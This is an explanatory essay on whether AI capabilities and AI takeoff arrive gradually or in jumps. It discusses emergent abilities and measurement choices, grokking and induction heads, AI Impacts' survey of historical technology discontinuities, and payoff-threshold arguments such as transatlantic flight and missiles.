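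Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that another researcher had identified there appeared under one of two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exactly matching answer, and the other only for ranking the right option first. BIG-Bench also used many other measures, often several for the same task, but at most 5 of its 39 preferred measures showed possible emergence. Finally, the abrupt improvements that LaMDA had shown on some tasks disappeared when they rescored those tasks with the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities that a model gives to each option.

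This is strong evidence that the scoring method produced many of the reported jumps, especially in arithmetic. The jumps can still matter, because someone who needs a correct sum gets no benefit from an answer with four of its five digits right, so usefulness can rise abruptly even when the underlying skill improves gradually.

### Abilities that stay abrupt on smooth measures

The Brier score can also improve when ability doesn't. A model that guesses at random among four options and is always certain of its guess has an average Brier score of 1.5. If it learns to give each option a probability of 25%, its score falls to 0.75, which looks like a large improvement, but it still can't tell which answer is right. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, warned that a better Brier score doesn't always mean better performance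 on the task.

Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and compared their results on 12 sets of tasks with their loss on the training text. On eight of the sets, performance improved smoothly from the start. On the other four, two exams and two sets of mathematical word problems, it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. On the exams, the researchers also measured the probability that the models assigned to the correct option, and this continuous measure showed a threshold in the same place. Performance climbed gradually beyond the threshold, so the rate of improvement changed without a jump in performance. Someone who extended the flat part of the curve would still have failed to predict the improvement.

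A continuous measure isn't necessarily predictable either. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On one science exam, the log-probability of the correct answer was strongly correlated with training computation for about 90% of the questions. When they calculated how probable the correct answer was compared with the other options, only about 40% of the questions had such a strong correlation, because this measure also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. If a larger model doubles the probability of the right answer from 1% to 2% but raises a wrong one from 0.5% to 3%, it will now get the question wrong. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting how the probabilities of the wrong answers change as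 well, and using the Brier score does not remove that requirement.

Chance also affects whether a jump appears. Developers of large models usually train only one model of each size, because training is expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times with different random starting points. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some models did well, others failed, and few fell in between. As models got larger, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the average result and the share of successful models rose gradually.

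Suppose that a model's chance of learning a skill is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five successive sizes. A developer who trains one model of each size may see two failures followed by three successes and conclude that the third size is the threshold. Another developer who does the same might find it at the second or fourth. The jump from one model to the next is real, but the size at which it appears depends partly on luck.

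Zhao and colleagues still found two separate groups when they replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure based on loss. They found the same pattern in a more realistic experiment with Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of language models. They reset parts of the final layers at random 80 times and trained each version on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most versions of the smallest model scored near zero. At 10% the versions split into two groups, and above 20% all of them did about as well as random guessing or better. Much of this apparent ability came from learning to answer in the multiple-choice format.

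The addition experiment also had a more definite threshold. No model with fewer than three layers learned to handle the longer numbers, but some models with three layers did. This threshold was at a smaller size than the jump in the most common result, so someone looking at a single series of models could easily have misplaced it.

Researchers still disagree about how general these exceptions are. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) predicts that abilities that appear suddenly when scored against a pass mark will emerge gradually on a continuous measure, and accepts that a break in the continuous measure would be evidence against this. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a small model's output changed abruptly at the same point in training. *Understanding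 AI from the Inside*, a large survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples and inside the models. The evidence favours the survey's conclusion, though many of the clearest exceptions come from small models.

### Smooth totals made of sudden steps

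A measure can hide jumps as well as create them. Loss usually falls smoothly as models get larger, approximately following a power law. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that this smooth curve is the sum of many sudden drops. In this model, knowledge consists of separate skills, called quanta, which a network either has or lacks. Some skills help with many predictions and others with few, and the network learns the most useful ones first.

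For example, suppose that each prediction requires exactly one skill, and that skill *k* is required in 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) of cases. The first skill covers half of all predictions, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth. If the loss is the share of predictions for which the network lacks the skill, it equals 1/(*n* + 1) once the network has learned the first *n* skills. It is 50% after one skill, 9% after ten and 1% after a hundred. The network learns the hundredth skill all at once, but this lowers the loss only from 1.00% to 0.99%, so the loss curve looks smooth. More generally, if the frequency of skills falls in proportion to *k*^−(1 + α), the remaining loss falls in proportion to *n*^−α. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses this result to derive how loss should depend on model size and the amount of data.

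Each skill affects the loss according to how often it is needed, which may have little to do with how much it matters. A skill that helps with one prediction in a million would have no noticeable effect on the total loss, even if it made the model dangerous. If the quanta model is right, a smooth loss curve is very little evidence that particular abilities will arrive smoothly.

Michaud and colleagues described their evidence from real language models as tentative. They sorted a model's behaviour into skills automatically and found that the frequencies of those skills roughly followed the power law that their theory required. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quanta model predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps. It proposes another model, the "domino" model, in which learning one skill sets off the next,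 but reports that this doesn't fully describe the data either. Both models treat skills as separate units.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for the hidden steps directly. They trained a small network to add three-digit numbers and separated its loss both by individual example and by the direction in which the network's parameters were moving. They then grouped examples whose loss changed at similar times. In one group, 97% of the examples required carrying a digit. When they grouped examples by their ordinary loss curves instead, the highest share in any group was 51%, so even the loss on single examples hid when the network learned to carry.

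Kangaslahti and colleagues also counted how many groups had a "breakthrough" after the overall loss had levelled off. The share was 35.5% with their method and zero with ordinary loss curves. However, they defined the start of a breakthrough as the point where a curve accelerates most, and even a gentle curve has such a point. The count therefore shows that learning continued without appearing in the overall loss, but the evidence that it was sudden comes from the shapes of the curves. A second small network, trained on Wikipedia, showed similar sudden changes for particular grammatical constructions.

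### Grokking and induction heads

Sometimes an abrupt change in behaviour has a gradual cause inside the network. In "grokking", a network quickly learns its training examples but fails on new ones for a long time, then starts getting them right fairly suddenly. The standard example is modular addition, in which 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Grokking also shows up on a continuous score, because the loss on new examples falls sharply too.

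Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that small networks learned to solve this problem by treating numbers as angles and addition as rotation around a circle. This let the researchers measure how much of the mechanism was present at each point in training. The network first memorised its training examples. It then gradually built the rotation mechanism while still relying on memory, so its results on new examples barely changed. Its performance on new examples rose sharply when the network finally removed the memorised answers.

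Nanda and colleagues call a quantity that tracks such hidden development a progress measure. They could construct theirs only because they had already studied the finished mechanism. As Barez and colleagues point out, grokking experiments also differ from the training of large language models in several ways, including the amount of data and how many times the network sees each example, and nobody has shown that the numerical results from these experiments carry over to such models.

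Induction heads, an example from language models, are components that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict that the same thing will follow it again. After the sequence A B C A B, they predict C. Barez and colleagues describe experiments by Catherine Olsson and others at the AI company Anthropic, who found that induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. Over the same period, the models became much better at in-context learning, or using earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. Olsson's team measured this by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. The overall loss, however, showed only a small bump.

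To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, Olsson's team changed the models' design so that the mechanism could form more easily. Single-layer models, which normally never acquire this kind of in-context learning, then acquired it, and deeper models acquired it earlier. This is better evidence of causation than a coincidence in timing. But the change was abrupt only in a relative sense, since it took about as much training as everything before it. Later work, which Barez and colleagues also describe, found that in controlled settings many individual heads develop this behaviour gradually, and their combined contributions produce a sharp change. In-context learning can thus improve suddenly while both the overall loss and the separate components change smoothly.

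### Phase transitions

Researchers often call these events phase transitions, a term from physics for a change in the state of a large system at a particular value of some condition, such as temperature or pressure. When water boils at ordinary pressure, its density falls about 1,600-fold at 100°C. Other transitions have no jump. As iron warms, its magnetisation shrinks continuously and reaches zero at about 770°C, where the curve of magnetisation against temperature has a sharp corner. Mathematically, the jump and the corner exist only in the limit of an infinitely large system. A finite system changes over a narrow range of temperatures, which shrinks as the system grows. A litre of water has about 3 × 10^25 molecules, so the range is far too narrow to notice.

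Writers on AI use the term more loosely than physicists do. Wei and colleagues used it for a dramatic change that nobody would have foreseen from smaller systems, and Barez and colleagues use it for any qualitative shift, whether or not it is discontinuous. A steep curve isn't enough to meet the physics definition.

The 100-step task fails the test because there is no fixed critical error rate around which the change becomes sharper as the task gets longer. To go from 10% to 90% success on 100 steps, a system has to cut its error rate per step about 22-fold, from 2.3% to 0.1%. On 10,000 steps, it has to cut the rate from 0.023% to 0.001%, which is again about 22-fold. A longer task requires a lower error rate, but the same proportional improvement takes the system from usual failure to usual success.

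Grokking and induction heads fit the definition poorly for a different reason. They are events during training, whereas a phase transition describes how a system's state depends on a condition such as temperature. A closer analogy would use the amount of data or the size of the network as the condition. Research based on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, tries to make the connection precise by estimating a network's effective complexity as it trains. According to Barez and colleagues, these estimates change at the same points as known stages of learning, but researchers have mostly matched the two after the fact and have not predicted a transition.

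The two groups of networks in Zhao and colleagues' experiments are a more promising case. The networks either learned to add long numbers or failed, much as a small system near its boiling point can be a liquid or a gas but is rarely in between. In physics, the range of temperatures over which both states are likely narrows as the system grows. An equivalent result for AI would be that larger networks switch from almost certain failure to almost certain success over a smaller proportional change in their training data.

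## Jumps measured in the history of technology

A smooth record in AI so far is weak reassurance if technologies have often jumped in the past. If such jumps have been rare, people who predict one for AI need a reason why AI is different. AI Impacts spent several years looking for past jumps, and *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the results for 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the price of books.

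### From a record to a number of years

The George Washington Bridge shows how AI Impacts converts a new record into years of past progress. Korzekwa notes that the longest suspension span had grown from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, which is about 3.8 metres a year. The new bridge added 503 metres in 1931, which would have taken about 134 years at that rate. Subtracting the two years that had actually passed leaves a jump of about 132 years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* gives the same figure.

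This calculation assumes that spans had been growing linearly. On an exponential curve through the same two records, which grows by 1.1% a year, the bridge was only 54 years early. Neither a straight line nor an exponential curve fits the history of bridge spans well. The researchers tried several straight lines, and the George Washington Bridge was at least ten years early on all of them, but three of the eight jumps they had found in the record disappeared on some lines.

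The size of a jump also depends on how slow earlier progress was. In 1834 the Great Suspension Bridge in Switzerland added only 95 metres to the record span, less than a fifth of what the George Washington Bridge added. But AI Impacts puts it 403 years ahead of trend, because spans had grown so slowly until then.

### Ten jumps of more than a century

Across the 38 trends, AI Impacts found 88 jumps of ten years or more. Most were departures from trends too short or erratic to extrapolate reliably. Only 14 were robust departures of more than a century from a well-established trend. Ten events produced these 14 jumps, with some events causing jumps in more than one trend.

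| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of largest ship | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
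| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
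| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material loses all electrical resistance | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one such jump. On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of one in any given year, but these jumps accounted for about 14% of all progress. Their share can be this large because a single jump can equal many years of progress at the usual rate. For example, a trend that gained one unit a year for 860 years and then 140 units in a day would have a jump rate of about 0.1% a year, and 14% of its progress would have come on that one day.

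Jumps were much more common in trends that tracked a useful feature of a product other than its main purpose, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun. Counting smaller and less certain jumps, the 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Six trends tracked something closer to a product's overall performance, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day, and none of them had a jump of more than a century.

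In two of the ten events, a feature jumped without much benefit to anyone. The *Great Eastern* apparently never filled its holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, could send a shell 25 miles up, but its shells were small, its barrel needed frequent replacement and it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. This fits Christiano's argument that progress is smoother in whatever people are working hard to improve, though six performance trends are a small sample.

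### Nuclear explosives

Nuclear weapons produced the largest jump in the table, and the one people cite most often in the takeoff debate. Engineers compare explosives by their relative effectiveness, which is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of the explosive. Chemical explosives took about a thousand years to go from 0.5 to 2, or two doublings. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 in 1945, another eleven doublings. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, if that progress was exponential. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed trend. A straight line through the rounded figures gives about three million years, but every fit that AI Impacts tried gave more than 3,000.

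The first nuclear weapons show no clear jump in explosive energy per dollar. AI Impacts estimates, in 2014 dollars, that TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. An additional early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 including a share of the whole programme's cost. These estimates are rough, and they favour TNT because they count the whole nuclear bomb but only the filling of a conventional one. AI Impacts also had no long series of earlier prices for comparison. Still, it seems unlikely that the first nuclear weapons were a dramatically cheaper way to buy explosive energy.

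Yudkowsky's claim that no slightly worse nuclear bomb came first holds for energy per kilogram, but someone who believes in gradual progress can point to energy per dollar. Cost is a good test of gradualism because buyers care about it and many people work to reduce it, but it leaves out much of what made the bomb important. With the bomb, one aircraft could carry the equivalent of about 20,000 tons of TNT, which would otherwise have taken thousands of aircraft. Similarly, AI performance per dollar could improve smoothly even if what one system can do changes suddenly.

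Grace lists several features of nuclear weapons that might explain the jump. They relied on newly discovered physics, they need a minimum amount of material to sustain a chain reaction, and the Manhattan Project spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had previously spent on explosives research. Scientists also recognised the possibility so late that it was already worth a huge effort. AI Impacts attributes the size of the jump mainly to the enormous gap between the energy in atomic nuclei and in chemical bonds, not to the chain reaction.

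### Trends that stayed smooth

Many famous inventions caused little or no jump in the trends they should have affected. The researchers found no jump of even ten years from penicillin in the trend for syphilis deaths in the United States. Deaths fell steeply, but the fastest drop came slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, often credited with transforming the American cotton industry, was 10 to 25 years ahead of a noisy trend. The energy of particle accelerators and the capacity of telecommunications cables also grew without a substantial jump.

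The study included two AI trends, one of them in chess. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* follows the Elo rating of the best chess program on a Swedish list from 1984 to 2018. The largest departure from a straight line was a jump in 2008 equal to four years of progress at the earlier rate, and part of it came from a change in the computers that the Swedish testers used. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but the list shows no unusual change around that time. This supports the gradual view, since machines passed the best human player without a break in the trend. However, chess programs do not write better chess programs, so their record cannot show what happens when a technology starts to improve itself.

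The second trend was the error rate in ImageNet, an image-recognition contest. The neural network AlexNet won in 2012, and its win led much of the field to adopt its approach. Its error rate was only a few years ahead of the trend, but the trend was based on two years of earlier results, too few to judge well how surprising AlexNet's result was.

### Jumps and changes of rate

In 15 of the 38 trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at least once. In 14 of those 15, at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace infers that someone who sees a jump should expect a much higher chance of further fast progress, though she describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

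Superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, are a good example of a jump. After their discovery in 1911, the highest temperature at which one worked rose by about 0.4 degrees a year. In 1986, researchers found a ceramic that could superconduct at around 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero), roughly the limit that the accepted theory allowed. A year later a related ceramic did so at over 90 kelvin, and by 1988 the record was about 125. AI Impacts puts the new rate of progress at 5.7 degrees a year.

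Part of the link comes from the method, because the first record after a change of rate can look like a jump. If progress sped up 14-fold, as it did for superconductors, and the next record came ten years later, the researchers would record a jump of 130 years even if progress had been steady at the new rate. This doesn't explain the superconductor jump, which took one year, but it could explain others where the data are sparse.

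A jump can also come before a long pause. The Pyramid of Djoser was the first of five record-breaking pyramids that raised the height of the tallest structure from 13 to 146.5 metres within about a century. Nobody then built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. So a jump is some evidence that progress has sped up, but not that it will stay fast.

### The *Great Eastern* and the choice of curve

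Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship *Great Eastern* had about six times the volume of any other ship when it was launched in 1858. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) compares it with the Royal Navy's largest warships because AI Impacts had no long record of ship sizes in general. Those warships had been about as big as the largest civilian ships a few years before the launch. The paper puts the *Great Eastern* 416 years ahead of an exponential trend in tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity, and 407 years ahead of one in weight.

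Warships had been growing faster and faster, however, and a hyperbola fits their record well. On this curve, one divided by the cube of the tonnage falls in a straight line and reaches zero in about 1869, when the predicted tonnage becomes infinite. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 years ahead of the hyperbola in tonnage and 13 in weight.

The *Great Eastern* was still an unusual ship, despite the smaller numbers. The fitted curve reaches infinity in 1869, so no ship launched in 1858 can be more than 11 years early, whatever its size. On the same curve, a ship as big as the *Great Eastern* was due only about a month before the infinity. Jumps measured in years have to be small whenever a fitted curve is close to an infinity, so a forecaster who fits a hyperbola to AI progress could record almost any leap as a minor one.

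Ship sizes soon fell far below the hyperbola. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere found that nobody built a ship longer than this one until 1899, which gives a jump of 41 years. This figure measures how long other builders took to catch up, so nobody could have known it in 1858. It would still be more useful than either of AI Impacts' figures to a rival wondering how long a competitor might keep its lead.

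Sempere also looked at the time it takes to travel around the world. The first aircraft to hold the record, in 1931, was 11 years ahead of the past trend if progress is measured in days saved per year, and 40.5 years ahead if it is measured as the percentage fall in travel time per year. The size of a jump is most uncertain where no simple curve fits the earlier data. Grace reports jumps in all ten trends that looked linear at some times and exponential at others, but in only about half of the twenty that kept one shape. Some of the 88 jumps are therefore probably failures of extrapolation more than sudden advances in technology.

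### How common jumps are in general

AI Impacts set out to find jumps, so the 32% figure cannot be the share of all technologies that jump. AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggestions, many from people it had asked for examples of discontinuous progress and some in response to a bounty. It then chose measures partly for how likely they seemed to contain a jump. It describes the figure as a loose upper bound.

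This kind of selection can have a large effect. Suppose that a tenth of all trends contain a large jump, and that people are four times as likely to suggest a trend with one as a trend without. Then 31% of the suggested trends would contain a large jump, almost exactly the share AI Impacts found.

Sempere later tried to avoid the problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. He read about each one and judged that 19 had probably had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of them big (24% of the 50 technologies), including aviation, printing, radar and aluminium. He guessed that a third of those 12 (8% of the 50) would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard for a large and robust jump.

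Sempere's sample is less biased than AI Impacts', but his judgements are much rougher. He relied mostly on encyclopedia articles and his own impressions, and did not calculate the size of each jump. He acknowledged that someone interested in discontinuities might see too many. The guess of one third has some support, because an AI Impacts researcher replied that the group had investigated eight of the same technologies and found large, robust jumps in three. But these were again cases that had looked likely to show jumps, and a broad category such as robotics contains many trends, any one of which might have jumped. The 8% figure is probably closer to the truth for jumps as large as those in the table, though the margin of error is wide.

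### A base rate for AI

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* calls the base rate of large jumps "extremely low" and finds no convincing argument for treating AI as an exception, though it leaves the question open. AI Impacts wrote this before it finished collecting cases. Grace later said the completed study made jumps seem more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

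For takeoff, the relevant chance is that AI will pass human ability during a large jump. The share of progress that came in large jumps is a better starting point for estimating this than the 0.1% chance of a jump in a particular year. A large jump covers many levels of ability at once, so it is much more likely than an ordinary year to include the human level. The share was 14% across AI Impacts' trends and 38% in those that had at least one large jump. If only 8% of technologies have such a jump, which is Sempere's lower estimate, the share across all technologies would be about 3%. History therefore supports a starting estimate between 3% and 14%, before considering anything particular to AI.

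Even this range applies only loosely, because AI improves much faster than bridges or ships. In a measure that doubles every year, a century of progress is a factor of about 10^30. The George Washington Bridge nearly doubled the old record, which would be 11 months of progress in such a measure. The *Great Eastern*'s sixfold increase would be about two and a half years of progress, and the nuclear bomb's jump would be eleven years. Of the three, only the bomb would pass AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. So a forecaster could accept that century-sized jumps in AI are very unlikely and still expect a jump proportionally as large as the *Great Eastern*'s.

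AI Impacts also leaves out measures that start from zero, because the first example of anything is infinitely far ahead of its trend. This matters for AI, where a new system may do something that no earlier system could do. AI Impacts answers that an important new ability would also cause a jump in some broader measure that already had a history, such as how well people can turn resources into profit. That is plausible for abilities that companies can sell quickly, but less so for those that developers keep secret or customers are slow to adopt.

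Some people who expect a fast takeoff object to forecasting from past jumps. They argue that the power of the first nuclear bomb depended on physics, and that a forecaster in 1800 would have learned almost nothing about it by averaging over ships and buildings. The usual reply is that a base rate is only a starting point, and that forecasters should abandon it when they learn something as specific as "this bomb uses a new source of energy". Both sides can accept that reply, but they disagree about whether human-level AI would differ from earlier AI as nuclear explosives differed from chemical ones, or would be a larger version of what already exists, and counting past jumps cannot settle that question.

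The history also supports the possibility of a sudden acceleration more than that of a sudden jump. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, while 12 had a large and robust jump, and a lasting change of rate can eventually matter more. None of these trends followed a technology that did much of the research behind its own improvement, so they are poor evidence about how abruptly AI progress might accelerate if AI systems took over that work.

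## When a minimum requirement turns steady progress into a sudden gain

The first non-stop transatlantic flight and the first intercontinental ballistic missile, two of the jumps in AI Impacts' survey that equalled a century or more of earlier progress, happened for the same reason. Planes and missiles had been getting faster for years, but their speed could not affect the record for crossing the ocean fastest until they had the range to cross it.

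A payoff threshold is a level that a quantity must reach before improving it brings much benefit. AI Impacts gives the example of boats that improve continuously but bring a large gain only once they can reach the next island. Some people argue that AI takeoff will be sudden because AI will cross such a threshold.

### Aeroplanes and missiles over the Atlantic

Passenger liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across the Atlantic in 1919. Their modified bomber took about 16 hours, at roughly four times the average speed of the fastest liner. Early aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, but a non-stop crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles. Grace points out that the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly what the record-holding liner averaged in 1909. If it could have crossed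 the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships.

The size of the jump therefore depended on how long speed kept improving while range was too short. Suppose that aeroplane speed doubled every eight years, from 30 miles per hour in 1903 to 120 in 1919, while ships stayed at 30. If aeroplanes had reached a range of 1,600 miles in 1911, the record would have doubled. They reached it in 1919, so the record quadrupled. If they had taken until 1927, it would have increased eightfold.

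A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it can go far only if it starts fast. If we ignore air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a projectile launched at 45 degrees, the angle that takes it furthest, travels *v*²/*g*, where *v* is its launch speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. To cover 1,600 miles it must start at about 5 kilometres per second, so its speed over the ground is about 7,000 knots. The Soviet R-7, which first flew successfully in August 1957, was faster still. By Grace's rough calculation, it cut the minimum time for sending a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

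A missile's average speed over the ground grows with the square root of its range, so a missile that could fly only 100 miles would average about 1,750 knots. That was several times the speed of the aircraft then crossing the Atlantic, but the missile could not affect the record because it could not cross the ocean.

Rockets were improving faster than aircraft, and a rocket that could cross an ocean had to fly far faster than the existing record. If aircraft had improved as quickly, the jump might not have happened. Grace argues that someone watching both trends could have predicted the jump and estimated its minimum size, even without knowing when it would come.

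A new technology can also overtake an old one without a jump. If rockets climb a little higher each year and eventually pass the highest-flying aircraft, the altitude record starts rising faster but does not jump. For Atlantic crossings, the range requirement delayed the switch until the new technology was already far ahead.

The record is also a poor guide to how useful the first flight was. Airlines did not begin regular transatlantic passenger services by aeroplane until 1939, because such services also had to meet minimum requirements for payload, cost and safety.

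### The last missing component

One version of the argument for AI assumes that human-level ability depends on several components working together, and that a system missing one of them is far less capable than a complete system. If the other components are already strong, and developers find the last one in a single step or a few quick ones, ability will rise suddenly. Yudkowsky has argued similarly that an AI built on 19 of 20 critical insights may have far less than 95% of the complete system's ability. He compared this to the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes, which were not just slightly slower aeroplanes.

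One candidate for the missing component is the ability to learn on the job. The essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* observes that AI companies train their models separately in skills such as navigating a web browser or building financial models in Excel. It argues that this training would be pointless if AI systems could soon learn such skills at work, as people do. However, people already pay for AI systems that learn little on the job, so these systems have value without this ability, although adding it could still bring a large gain.

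The assumption that the last component will arrive quickly may also be wrong. Some people think intelligence rests on one simple idea, which somebody might find all at once. AI Impacts replies that few of the many simple ideas people have discovered caused large jumps. If developers already have the idea and lack only enough hardware to run it, progress would more likely be continuous.

### Replacing a whole worker

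A second version starts from the fact that AI is better at some skills than others. Suppose a job needs five skills, and an AI system has 1/16, 1/4, 1, 4 and 16 times the human level in them. If every skill doubles each year, the weakest reaches the human level after four years. By then the others are at 4, 16, 64 and 256 times the human level, so the first system that can do the whole job does most of it far better than the person it replaces.

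This assumes that the employer gets little from an AI system that can do only part of the job. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives examples where that is plausible, such as a cook who follows most of a recipe or a drummer who is mostly on the beat. AI Impacts thinks such cases are unusual because people and machines can normally share the work. Drivers already navigate by computer, for example, so self-driving cars will not bring a sudden improvement in navigation. AI Impacts grants that some strengths are hard to share. A computer that reacts quickly but cannot drive safely can give a human driver only a little of that advantage, through automatic emergency braking.

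### Overtaking people in competition

In the third version, the threshold is at the human level because people do most of the world's valuable work, not because anything special happens inside the AI at that point. A system slightly worse than people gets little of that work, but a slightly better one could get a great deal of it.

How sudden this would be depends on how much people differ. If AI performance doubles every year and the best worker is 10% better than the worst, AI will go from matching the worst to matching the best in less than two months. If the best is ten times better, that will take more than three years. AI Impacts thinks the human range is too wide for a sharp threshold. It adds that AI's advantage over any one person varies by task, so AI would take over even one person's tasks at different times.

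### The investment reply

The main objection to all three arguments is that investors respond to large rewards. In AI Impacts' example, guns fire bullets at 100 metres per second, and a gun that could reach just over 500 would be a hundred times more useful than one that fell just short. Manufacturers would be willing to build the faster gun even if it cost nearly a hundred times as much. Bullet speed would jump when it appeared, but buyers would gain little at first because the higher price would offset most of the added usefulness.

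Investment can turn a jump in net benefit into a sharp change in how fast it grows. Suppose an ordinary gun is worth $200 to its owner and costs $100, while the fast gun is worth $20,000. Buyers have a reason to switch once the fast gun costs less than $19,900, because its net benefit then exceeds the ordinary gun's $100. Net benefit doesn't jump at that point, but if the cost then falls by 20% a year, the net benefit reaches about $470 after a month and $4,080 after a year.

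Nuclear weapons fit this pattern. They greatly increased explosive energy per kilogram, but not clearly per dollar. But the reply is about value to the buyer. A city within range of a missile faces the full increase in explosive power, whatever the weapon cost. Similarly, the first very capable AI might be barely worth its cost to the company that built it and still be a sudden change for everyone else.

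In a related reply, Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of very powerful AI will come first. He expects that version to bring almost as much economic growth and military power as the full one. His reasoning about money is similar to AI Impacts'. If a developer can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile to spend half as much six months earlier on an AI that could transform the world but not take it over.

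The first flights across the Atlantic are a useful test of this argument. A few weeks before Alcock and Brown's nonstop flight, another aeroplane crossed the ocean in several hops. Its longest hop covered more than half the distance in about 15 hours, but the whole journey took more than ten days, longer than a fast liner needed. So a slightly worse version did come first, but it had none of the nonstop flight's speed advantage over ships. Christiano's conclusion depends on the worse version being nearly as useful, which it isn't when there is a payoff threshold.

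### Knowing, buying and trying

Investment can smooth a threshold only if people know where it is. The gun makers know that they need 500 metres per second. Aviators knew the width of the Atlantic, and the *Daily Mail* had offered a large cash prize for crossing it. Nobody knows as precisely what AI still lacks. If investors give an expensive project a one in ten chance of supplying the missing component, they will spend at most about a tenth of what success would be worth, so the gain from a success will be at least ten times the cost. The less likely success seems in advance, the less investors will spend, and the larger the gain will be relative to the cost if the project succeeds.

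Money must also be able to buy progress towards the threshold. A rich backer in 1905 could have paid for a bigger fuel tank, but not for engines that nobody yet knew how to build. AI developers are better placed in one respect, because they can buy more computing power and use it to train larger models or make more attempts at a problem. Christiano expects them to accept slower or more expensive systems to get a valuable general ability early, so that the ability first appears in a weak form. This works when extra computing power can make up for a poor design, but not when the system needs an idea that nobody has had.

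Finally, people must be trying to get the benefit. Christiano uses this condition to explain why evolution could produce a sudden gain in technological ability that AI companies would not. Although the companies are clearly trying, their customers may not be. The *‘tech economics’ directory*, a collection of notes on technology and productivity, argues that existing companies are so committed to using people as their basic unit that they must be redesigned to exploit new possibilities. Unused capability can therefore build up, and companies may adopt it abruptly in a crisis. A useful but incomplete AI system could exist for years without producing the gradual economic effects that Christiano expects.

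### Cars and horses

People in the takeoff debate disagree about how to interpret the replacement of horses by cars. Some see it as a warning against extrapolating trends. Breeders kept making horses faster, and an investor who extended that trend would have put money into the horse economy just before engines made it obsolete.

Christiano sees the history of cars as gradual. People built many poor cars before they built good ones, and he thinks new methods usually start out worse than old ones but improve faster. Anyone who plots the progress of both can see roughly when the new method will overtake the old one. His critics answer that early cars attracted little money because they were poor. In their view, cars had little effect until they became good enough, and the money that then arrived could make them improve even faster. Christiano responds that in large and valuable fields, investors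 usually notice the new method well before it overtakes the old one.

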